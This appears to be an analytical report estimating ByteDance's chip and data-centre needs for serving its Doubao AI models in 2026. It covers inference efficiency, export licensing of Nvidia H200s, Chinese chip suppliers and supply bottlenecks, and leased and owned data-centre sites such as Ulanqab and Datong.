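According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a chip produces fewer tokens in total when it serves each user faster. The H200's highest throughput is three times its throughput at 50 tokens a second per user. Li and colleagues report limits for two ByteDance services that work out to minimum speeds of 25 and 50 tokens a second per user. DeepSeek delivered 20 to 22, so ByteDance may need more chips than DeepSeek to produce the same number of tokens.

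For a total like Doubao's, 30% utilisation is still a fair starting point. The Doubao figure very likely includes cached tokens, and DeepSeek's service reached 37% with cached tokens included. Another estimate uses DeepSeek's throughput instead of assuming a utilisation rate. DeepSeek's chips each handled about 430 million tokens a day. At that rate, 50 trillion tokens a day would need 117,000 chips, or 73,000 after adjusting for Doubao 1.6's smaller number of active parameters. The adjusted figure for 180 trillion is about 260,000.

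### Why writing is limited by memory

A model processes a prompt all at once but generates its answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. During generation, the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again for every token, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

Doubao 1.6's active parameters take up 46 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H800 can read about 3.4 terabytes of memory a second, so reading them takes about 13 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. The whole model is too big for one chip, but splitting it across several leaves the ratio between the two times about the same.

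Providers reduce the waste by writing answers for many users together, because one fetch can then serve all of them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, calculate how many tokens a chip must process at once to keep its arithmetic units busy:

minimum batch = arithmetic speed ÷ memory speed

For Nvidia's older A100, the minimum batch is 312 trillion operations ÷ 2 trillion bytes, or 156 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because each expert processes only some of the tokens. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues study, sends each token to two of its eight experts, so a batch of 156 gives each expert only 39 tokens on average, and the experts reach at most 25% of the chip's peak speed. Doubao 1.6 activates only about a tenth of its parameters, so it would need a batch roughly ten times the usual minimum. On an H800, that would mean nearly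 3,000 people receiving answers at once.

Bigger batches have limited benefit because the chip must also reread each conversation's stored intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, for every new token. Users can't share these results unless their text is the same. The caches also take up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

Writing therefore takes a much larger share of the chips than of the tokens. Written output was 22% of DeepSeek's tokens but, based on the service's average speeds, occupied about 58% of the servers. The share varies a lot between services. In ByteDance's operations, Li and colleagues found that the best ratio of chip groups reading prompts to groups writing answers ranged from 1:5 to 9:1. One of the two services in their test had average prompts of about 3,000 tokens and answers of 350, and the other had prompts of about 7,800 and answers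 of 700, so output made up 8–10% of the tokens.

The difference between reading and writing also makes "H100-equivalent" a poor measure of the chips available in China. Zhu and colleagues compare five Nvidia chips, with prices relative to the cheapest:

| Chip | Relative price | Arithmetic, trillion operations a second | Memory speed, gigabytes a second | Memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
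| L20 | 1.00 | 119.5 | 864 | 48 |
| L40S | 1.08 | 362 | 864 | 48 |
| H20 | 1.85 | 148 | 4,096 | 96 |
| A800 | 2.26 | 312 | 2,039 | 80 |
| H800 | 5.28 | 989 | 3,430 | 80 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but 119% of its memory speed, at about a third of the price. It counts as about 0.15 of an H100-equivalent, but it could be at least as good as an H100 at writing answers.

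ByteDance was using H20s and L20s to run its models by 2025, according to Li and colleagues. These and other older chips already handle part of the workload, but it is unclear how much. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Chinese customers own but doesn't give a separate figure for ByteDance.

Li and colleagues say that HeteroScale manages "tens of thousands" of chips, which together process trillions of input tokens and generate hundreds of billions of output tokens each day. This is the closest we have to a direct measurement of Doubao's needs, but it is too vague to be very useful. Taken literally, it could mean anything from about 2,000 to 45,000 chips per trillion daily tokens. The formula's estimate of 1,800 H100s is just below that range, which is unsurprising because many of the real chips are much weaker.

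### Cached text and video

Cached input could make the basic estimate far too high. In the earlier example with 5% video and 90% of the rest cached, only about 17 trillion of June's daily tokens were uncached text input or text output. At DeepSeek's utilisation of 21%, which excludes cached tokens, this text would need about 44,000 H100s, not 320,000.

That is probably too low, because cached tokens still take up memory and slow down the generation of new tokens. 证券时报 reported that Volcano Engine charges a fifth as much for cached tokens as for fresh input. At that price, cached tokens would bring in more than half the revenue in the earlier example of agent work, where they made up 89% of tokens. Either they cost more to serve than calculated here, or they are very profitable.

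Video, by contrast, could require more computation than the estimate assumes. The rule of two operations per active parameter assumes that the model processes each token once, but a typical video generator processes the whole clip many times as it turns random noise into a picture. The tokens that Volcano Engine bills for may also not correspond to the units that the model processes.

Prices are a crude guide to how much computing each token needs. Seedance 2.0's list price per token is about 23 times the average price for programming and agent work with Doubao 2.1 Pro. If computing rose in proportion to price and 5% of tokens were video, video would need 55% of the computing. The true share is probably smaller because video likely has higher margins, but video could still require a lot of chips.

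### How ByteDance makes serving cheaper

ByteDance's engineers have published several ways to get more tokens from each chip. One improves on the separation of reading and writing that Volcano Engine adopted early. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) describes KVDirect, a ByteDance system that speeds up the transfer of the key-value cache from the reading chips to the writing chips. According to the paper, using the same type of chip for both jobs leaves memory unused on the reading chips and arithmetic units idle on the writing chips.

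MegaScale-Infer divides the work of writing further by putting the model's experts on one set of chips and its attention parts, which read the key-value cache, on another. Several sets of attention chips can send their tokens to the same experts, which gives each expert a bigger batch. To keep both sides busy, it splits the requests into smaller batches and passes them back and forth, so that one side works on one batch while the other works on the next.

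Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 64 older Nvidia chips with three mixture-of-experts models of 132 to 317 billion parameters. The requests came from ByteDance's own services and had a median of 571 input tokens and 159 output tokens. They compared the system with vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Each system had to produce a token for every user within 150 milliseconds.

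MegaScale-Infer generated 1.28 times as many tokens per chip as TensorRT-LLM on the two smaller models and 1.90 times as many on the largest. Compared with vLLM, it generated 2.56 and 7.11 times as many, respectively. In a second test, the attention parts ran on H20 chips and the experts on L40S chips, which provide compute at low cost. For the same money, this setup generated up to 1.86 times as many tokens as TensorRT-LLM on H20s alone.

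These gains may not carry over to Doubao. The tests included no Doubao models, and the results cover only writing. The tests also allowed up to 150 milliseconds per token, or just under seven tokens a second, which is much slower than the two ByteDance services that Li and colleagues describe. ByteDance's earlier system may also have been better than the public systems, in which case ByteDance gained less by switching.

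HeteroScale saves chips by changing how many each service has during the day. Traffic in ByteDance's chat service is low overnight, rises sharply in the morning, dips at midday and peaks again in the afternoon. HeteroScale tracks how many tokens the service writes per second and adds or removes chips for reading prompts and chips for writing answers in a fixed ratio.

In one chat service that ran a Doubao 1.6 model, this reduced chip use by 41.3%. Results across ByteDance's services are less clear. Services with HeteroScale had GPU utilisation 26.6 percentage points higher than services without it, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Across all the services, utilisation rose by only 8.6 points after the wider rollout.

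Li and colleagues also report savings of hundreds of thousands of chip-hours a day. If that means 200,000 to 900,000, the savings equal 8,000 to 38,000 chips running all day. But most of the savings must come at quiet times, and ByteDance still needs enough chips for the morning rush. HeteroScale mainly frees chips for other work at night. It reduces the number ByteDance has to buy only if that work would otherwise need its own chips.

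Gains can be much larger when a model is new and engineers have barely tuned the software for it. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. An improvement that large reflects how badly the software ran at first more than how much a mature service could save.

### Whether efficiency reduces the need for chips

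If each token takes half as much computing and usage stays the same, ByteDance needs half as many chips. If the lower cost makes usage more than double, it needs more chips than before. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

The published gains are too small to have kept up with Doubao's growth in 2025. If ByteDance had achieved both MegaScale-Infer's best result against TensorRT-LLM and HeteroScale's 41.3% saving across all its services that year, each chip could have handled about 3.2 times as many tokens. Daily token use grew 12.5-fold, so ByteDance would still have needed nearly four times as many chips for inference by December. That number would be lower if cached tokens grew faster than other tokens.

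It is harder to tell how much of the growth came from cheaper serving. Lower prices give businesses a reason to use more, but in the free Doubao app, ByteDance decides whether to keep any savings or spend them on longer reasoning and more video.

Doubao 1.6 has one feature that reduces token use and another that increases it. The first is a mode in which the model decides whether a question needs long reasoning, which saves tokens on simple questions. ByteDance Seed reports that the model used long reasoning on 37% of questions in an easier test and 90–100% in difficult mathematics tests. The second feature, parallel decoding, lets the model use more tokens to think before it answers, and it raised the score on one hard mathematics test by 8 points.

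In early 2026, efficiency gains probably increased usage more than they reduced chip purchases. Jimeng's customers were already waiting in a queue, so ByteDance could immediately use any computing capacity it saved to serve them.

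## Tracing the demand into chip purchases

By August 2026, ByteDance had received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s in mainland China, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Its reported Nvidia budget of 100 billion yuan for the year would have bought about 715,000 at the price it expected to pay. The shortfall is a bigger problem for training new models than for serving Doubao, because inference can run on weaker chips, including Chinese ones.

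### Why inference can use weaker chips

Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Each chip works on part of the job, then all the chips combine their results and update the model before starting the next step, so one slow chip or connection can hold up all the others.

Inference is much easier to divide among chips. A small group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and answers requests without waiting for any other group. A company with weaker chips can run more copies, and if one group fails, only the users it was serving notice.

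Training also takes more arithmetic and memory than inference. Each token needs about three times as many operations, because training also calculates how to adjust every parameter in use. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one or two bytes for inference. A model with 230 billion parameters, like Doubao 1.6, would therefore need 3.7 terabytes, enough to fill 46 H100s before processing any text. A copy for inference would fit on three to six H100s.

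Software is another obstacle. A finished model repeats the same operations billions of times, so it can be worth spending months adapting it to an unfamiliar chip. But researchers training a model keep changing their code, and they may have to adapt it again after each change. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

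ByteDance can also choose which inference to run on weaker chips. Small models and jobs that can wait, such as labelling posts overnight, suit these chips better than a programming agent that writes thousands of tokens while its user waits. Memory speed matters too, which favours Nvidia's H20. Patel and colleagues consider chips with slower, cheaper memory unsuitable for large-scale inference.

Weaker chips may also be able to help with some training, because reinforcement learning involves inference. A model runs inference to write many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

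A chip with a low price can still be expensive to use. Suppose a chip does a quarter of an H200's work for a fifth of the price. ByteDance could replace each H200 with four of these chips for 20% less, but it would also need more servers, network connections and probably electricity. Those could easily cost more than the 20% saved.

### What ByteDance planned, ordered and received

The table separates what a government had allowed, what ByteDance planned to buy and what had arrived as of early December 2026. Reports about the company's chips often mix these up.

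| Chip | Plans and permissions | Bought or received | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | No figure for 2026 | In use by 2025, number unknown | About a third of an H800's |
| Nvidia H200 | Test order of 20,000; US clearance for up to 100,000 | About 10,000 in mainland China by August | $20,000 expected |
| Huawei | More purchases planned for 2027 | Long-standing supplier, number unknown | Unknown |
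| Cambricon | More purchases planned for 2027 | Long-standing supplier, number unknown | Unknown |
| Iluvatar CoreX | At least 50,000 | Tens of thousands bought, deliveries unconfirmed | "Favourable", amount unknown |
| ByteDance's own chip | More spending planned for 2027 | Unknown | Unknown |

Huawei and Cambricon may have supplied far more of ByteDance's new computing power in 2026 than Nvidia did, but the number of chips they supplied is unknown, so it is impossible to say how much Doubao traffic those chips could handle.

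### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The US government banned the H20 for a time before sales resumed. ByteDance can keep using the H20s it already owns, whatever happens to new sales.

H200 sales needed approval from both Washington and Beijing. Washington had already promised to allow some sales, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by letting officials consider export license applications case by case.

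The rule published in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Sending 100,000 H200s to each of ten Chinese companies would require American customers to take 2 million, which could become harder as they move to newer chips. Buyers also have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips incur a 25% tariff because they pass through the United States on the way from factories in Taiwan to China.

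Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to licence records whose release the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). These totals include chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

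Washington cleared ByteDance to buy up to 100,000 H200s. At the expected price of $20,000 each, they would cost about 14 billion yuan, a seventh of the 100 billion yuan that the company reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips. So even if Beijing had let in all of them, ByteDance could not have spent most of that budget on H200s.

Beijing's restrictions were the tighter limit. In July, *Game-changer* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases, which analysts saw as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". A few days later, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

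ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the following weeks. ByteDance's chips were only half of its planned test order. At $20,000 per chip, they would cost about 1.4 billion yuan, less than 2% of the 85 billion yuan it set aside for processors.

James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the remaining allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese regulators let companies ship chips to Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory. But Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that Hong Kong doesn't have the electrical power to run them.

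About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Running that many would take roughly 1,000 megawatts, based on ChinaTalk's hypothetical data centre.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At $20,000 each, that is about 120,000 chips. Kessler's testimony suggests that few chips had arrived before the quarter began. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong didn't yet count as sales, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

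On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Scarcity also seems to have raised prices inside China. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university purchase in October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. That is more than three times what ByteDance expected to pay per card, although a two-card purchase is a poor guide to the unit price in an order of 20,000.

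### Chinese suppliers and ByteDance's own chip

ByteDance was moving towards Chinese chips before the H200 deliveries began. In May, Feng reported that the company had given them a larger share of its 2026 budget to reduce political risk and comply with Beijing's wishes. So some of this spending would have gone to Chinese suppliers even if Nvidia's chips had been better value.

The main companies are Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and Cambricon, a smaller specialist. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described Cambricon's chips as especially popular at ByteDance.

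The best-documented new supplier is Iluvatar CoreX, a chip designer in Shanghai. On 18 June, Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that, according to two people, ByteDance had "quietly" bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar's AI processors. A week later, Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, described a plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips. Both reports probably describe the same deal, so adding their figures would count the same chips twice. Neither report shows how many chips ByteDance has installed.

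Even 50,000 chips would not carry much of Doubao's load if each were much weaker than an H100. The basic estimate of 1,800 H100s per trillion daily tokens gives these results:

| Assumed strength of each Iluvatar chip | H100-equivalents | Tokens per day | Share of June's 180 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an H100 | 25,000 | 14 trillion | 8% |
| A fifth of an H100 | 10,000 | 6 trillion | 3% |

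Daily use was growing by about 20 trillion tokens a month in early 2026, so on either assumption the order would cover less than a month's growth. The chips could handle several times as many tokens if most of the traffic came from the cache.

Liu reports that ByteDance was also talking to other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts name Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame among the smaller companies competing for such orders. Buying from several would reduce ByteDance's dependence on any one supplier, but its engineers would have to adapt their software to each new chip.

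ByteDance is also designing its own chip, in a unit of reportedly about 1,000 people. A company that runs the same few models at enormous scale can leave out features it doesn't need and avoid paying another designer's profit margin. But ByteDance still has to secure factory space at an outside manufacturer, along with memory and packaging, and other Chinese designers want the same things.

### What limits the supply of Chinese chips

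An AI chip starts as a silicon die, which a factory called a foundry prints with circuits. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the die so that data can travel quickly between them. A small layered board called a packaging substrate connects the assembly to the rest of the server. A shortage of any one of these parts limits the number of finished chips.

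SMIC is China's leading foundry. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that its capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many dies. SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, was poor, partly because AI dies are large and a single flaw can ruin one.

Tougher US rules have made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on 2 December 2026. TSMC had suspended some of the designers' advanced orders and was generally steering them towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are much older than the 7-nanometre class that SMIC uses for AI chips and fit fewer circuits into the same area. The rules could delay ByteDance's own chip if it relies on advanced production abroad. If SMIC makes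 the chip, ByteDance will be competing with Huawei and Cambricon for manufacturing capacity.

Patel and colleagues expected high-bandwidth memory to limit Chinese chip production more than foundries would. China had acquired about 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing restrictions in December 2024 and enforcing them.

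The researchers expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. By this forecast, Huawei would make fewer chips in all of 2026 than the 320,000 H100s in the basic estimate for Doubao in June.

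The forecast is more than a year old and assumed no smuggling. The researchers also warned that CXMT might improve faster than they expected. Sources in Reuters's December report say domestic production can't keep pace with demand, and the report emphasises foundries instead of memory. The bottleneck may have moved from memory to foundries, or both may be in short supply.

*ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, September 2026) reports that ByteDance, Huawei's chip division, the chip designer Hygon and packaging companies were all scrambling for packaging substrates. It also reports that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan (about $14.9 billion) a year on them by 2030.

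That sum is surprisingly large for substrates, which are only one part of a processor. It exceeds the 85 billion yuan that ByteDance planned to spend on all AI processors in 2026. If substrates made up a tenth of a processor's cost, 100 billion yuan of them would imply a trillion yuan of processors a year. The figure may instead cover finished chips or packaging more broadly. It is also a reported intention for 2030, so it doesn't explain any of the 2026 budget.

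### The November 2026 rule on chips abroad

Chinese companies, including ByteDance, could get around the shortage by renting Nvidia's best chips in another country, because US controls covered shipping a chip but generally not using it over the internet.

The US government narrowed this route in two steps. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that sending advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company requires a licence even if the chips go to another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). That covered a foreign subsidiary of ByteDance, for example. The guidance let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

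A Chinese company could still rent from a foreign-owned data centre. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at such rentals. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements because the US government sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

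The Associated Press says the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect in 90 days, which would be mid-February 2027. Both could be partly right if the rule is already in force but some of its requirements start later. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) calls it an interim final rule, which an agency can usually put into force before considering public comments.

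It is also unclear how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The early effects were on training. AsiaOne reported in December that the Chinese developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that losing access to foreign computing could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. ByteDance has more money and owns more chips than these start-ups, so it may have more ways to adapt.

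### The shift in 2027 budgets

Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese suppliers. Two of them said ByteDance would spend more on its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) summarises the same Reuters report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

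The companies hadn't decided how much to move. The only amounts in the report are for Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware. Applying the same fraction to ByteDance would be a guess, especially since the two companies depend on foreign data centres to different extents.

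Redirecting spending is easier than obtaining chips. If all three companies place larger orders with suppliers that use the same foundries and memory makers, the extra orders may mostly raise prices or lengthen waits. Three of Reuters's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Lower spending in 2027 would therefore not necessarily mean that people were using Doubao less.

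### Serving Doubao and training its successors

The timing suggests ByteDance didn't need H200s to serve Doubao's growth in early 2026. Daily use nearly tripled between late December and June, yet in July Kessler still described H200 shipments as very small. ByteDance must have served most of the increase with chips it already had, new Chinese chips and more efficient software. Its large Nvidia purchases in 2025 would have helped a great deal.

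The H200s that arrived later would add little capacity for serving users. By the basic estimate, 10,000 of them could handle 5 to 6 trillion tokens a day, equal to about eight days of growth in daily usage at the pace of early 2026. If Beijing allowed the imports to relieve the training bottleneck, ByteDance probably used most of the chips for training.

If ByteDance can't get enough Chinese chips for Doubao, it can keep the service running by making users wait longer, limiting free video or answering more questions with smaller models. It has fewer easy alternatives for training. It could train on Chinese chips, but it would have to adapt its software and might take longer to finish each model.

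Training and inference also compete for chips. If ByteDance loses access to computing abroad and has to train in China, it will want to use its best chips there for training, which would leave fewer for Doubao. A rule aimed mainly at training could therefore force ByteDance to buy more inference chips even if Doubao's usage stayed the same.

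## Tracing the demand into data centres

ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, or close to 5 gigawatts, and rents nearly all of it. Serving the Doubao models in June 2026 would have taken about an eighth of that, according to the basic chip estimate. The rest has to support everything else the company runs in China, including Douyin, advertising systems, storage and model training.

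### How much capacity ByteDance uses

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply, because power limits how many chips a building can run. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) has the best estimate for ByteDance. It introduces a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of more than 1,000 Chinese sites run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. That total excludes about 20 gigawatts with a scheduled opening date and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced.

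SemiAnalysis records the construction stage, expected delivery dates and tenant of each data centre building. For the leading operators, it also uses their customer mix to divide capacity among tenants.

ByteDance's share is hard to check because the company is private and publishes no accounts, and several of its largest data-centre landlords are unlisted too. GDS and VNET, the only Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its building-level data, so most readers can't check the one-fifth figure themselves.

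Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of even the national total differ by a factor of 15. Wallstreetcn reports that Goldman Sachs put China's capacity at 28 gigawatts in 2025, more than SemiAnalysis counted a year later. A fifth of the national total would be 4.8 gigawatts by SemiAnalysis's count and 5.6 gigawatts by Goldman's.

Epoch AI's figures for one Chinese campus work out to about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which can be used to convert the estimates of Doubao's chip needs into power. At that rate, the basic estimate of 320,000 H100s for June would need about 575 megawatts, or 12% of ByteDance's 4.8 gigawatts. The most demanding case in the earlier table, 1.9 million H100s, would need 3.4 gigawatts, or 71%. Doubao would therefore fit within ByteDance's existing capacity in both cases, though the second would leave only 1.4 gigawatts for everything else.

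However, leased space isn't necessarily full of working chips. Sean (2026), in *GDS Q3 2026*, reports that data halls take about 12 months to fill and that VNET had 330 megawatts not yet in use. Everlyn and colleagues also describe high vacancy across the country despite a shortage of capacity for AI, because developers designed many older sites for small tenants.

ByteDance can probably get data centres built fast enough, since Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year. Good chips are much harder to get.

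### What renting leaves out of the budget

In a typical large lease, the landlord pays for the building, power equipment and cooling, and the tenant installs its own servers. ByteDance's servers would then count towards its 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure, but the rent and electricity would not. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical data centre, construction was about 15% of the total cost. If ByteDance paid for none of the construction, the same budget would cover about 400,000 chips instead of the 340,000 estimated earlier.

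VNET's accounts give a rough upper estimate of the rent. *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026) reports that VNET's data-centre business took in 1.95 billion yuan from July to September 2025, when large customers were using 582 megawatts. If all that revenue had come from those customers, their rent would have been about 13 million yuan per megawatt a year. The true rate is lower, because VNET also has many small customers.

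| | Power | Rent per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Doubao in June 2026, basic estimate | 575 megawatts | About 8 billion yuan |
| All of ByteDance's capacity in China | 4.8 gigawatts | About 64 billion yuan |

Electricity could be an additional cost. Data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, pay about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 yuan in Beijing and on the east coast, according to a DoNews column. Running 575 megawatts of servers all year would cost about 1.8 billion yuan at the Ulanqab price and 3.3 billion yuan at 0.65 yuan, the midpoint of the Beijing and east coast range, excluding cooling.

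The headline budget therefore understates ByteDance's total computing costs by a lot, but it probably omits less than 12 billion yuan a year of the cost of serving Doubao in China. It omits much more where ByteDance rents the chips as well as the building.

ByteDance appears to want to own more of its buildings. In June 2026 it advertised for contractors to test "self-built" data centres of 22 to 60 megawatts per building, 钛媒体 reports. A month later it set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and in Zhongwei, another computing hub in the northwest, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. Their registered business is leasing non-residential property, so they may be meant to hold buildings. Volcano Engine was among the companies involved in 12 Inner Mongolian computing projects worth 186 billion yuan, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, but its share of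 that sum is unclear.

### The VNET campus at Ulanqab

Epoch AI has used satellite images to track the construction of a VNET campus in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing. ByteDance may be using the campus.

| Date | Stage | Power for servers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Land clearing begins | None | None |
| February 2025 | Five buildings under construction | None | None |
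| July 2025 | First building operating | 38 megawatts | 21,000 |
| November 2025 | Three buildings operating | 171 megawatts | 94,000 |
| December 2025 | Four buildings operating | 221 megawatts | 123,000 |
| September 2027 (projected) | Nine buildings operating | 700 megawatts | 388,000 |

The images show roofs and cooling equipment but not the servers inside. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate power and assumes that a building starts operating three months after its structure is complete. It also estimates that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, based partly on which chips were available.

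The estimate of 123,000 may therefore be dated too early, even if the buildings were ready by December 2025. If the halls took a year to fill, the newest ones would not have been full until late 2026.

Electricity data offer a loose check. Ulanqab's data centres used 3.3 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, while Caixin Global (2026) cites a local figure of 4 billion. Those totals average 760 to 920 megawatts. With its servers at full load, the VNET campus would account for about a quarter of that, not counting cooling. That is possible, but it's a lot for one campus in a city where Alibaba, Huawei and Apple also have data centres.

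At 1,800 H100s per trillion daily tokens, the campus's 123,000 H100-equivalents could handle about 68 trillion tokens a day, more than the entire Doubao load that Volcano Engine announced in December 2025. That comparison alone does not show that ByteDance needed the campus for Doubao.

That conclusion is open to question because Epoch AI labels ByteDance "speculative" as both owner and user of the chips, and because VNET has described the campus as built for large language models and handling training-related requests. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the city's big-data bureau lists ByteDance among the companies with model-training projects in Ulanqab, though it doesn't say which campus they use.

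If the best-documented site discussed here is linked to ByteDance and VNET described it accurately, it was mostly for building future models. ByteDance could still switch some of the chips to inference later.

### The 500-megawatt order and the larger plan

The clearest reported link between Doubao and a lease is ByteDance's order for about 500 megawatts of capacity from VNET, which Cao and Cai reported in March 2026. Their unnamed sources said ByteDance wanted more computing and storage to grow Doubao and its other AI technology. Neither company responded to requests for comment. The order equalled nearly two-thirds of the 783 megawatts that VNET had in service for large customers in September 2025.

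Cao and Cai don't name a site. Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will grow from 221 to 700 megawatts, an increase of 479 megawatts, which is close to the size of the order. This may be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to add the two as if they were separate projects.

A lease this large could commit ByteDance to spending far more on chips than on rent. At ChinaTalk's prices, filling 500 megawatts with AI servers would cost about $17 billion, or three-quarters of the planned 2026 budget. The cost would be lower if ByteDance used part of the space for storage or paid closer to $20,000 per chip.

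iFeng Tech cites a September South China Morning Post report that ByteDance was discussing another 5 to 6 gigawatts around Ulanqab with local data-centre providers. This would more than double its capacity in China. The DoNews column instead describes the plan as a new campus in the city's Jining district that ByteDance would finance with a $29.6 billion bank loan.

Press accounts conflict on whether ByteDance's $29.6bn loan is connected to its expansion in Inner Mongolia. A source quoted by Outlook Business said the money was for projects outside China, but The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* mentions the expansion when discussing what the loan pays for.

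In any case, the plan can't explain much of the 2026 budget. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for the VNET campus, 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres full of AI chips would cost $190 billion to $230 billion, eight to ten times the budget reported in December 2025. Wallstreetcn reports that companies had committed to 12.5 gigawatts at Ulanqab by June 2026, but only about 1.2 gigawatts were online in 2025. An executive at Envision, an energy company building data centres there, expected large-scale delivery only after 2028.

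### The site ByteDance owns at Datong

ByteDance is also building its own computing centre in Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi. Chen's *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China* reports an investment of 4.5 billion yuan and links it to demand for the company's AI services. Data Center Dynamics says the centre is meant to support Doubao and is owned by Volcano Cloud, which ByteDance controls.

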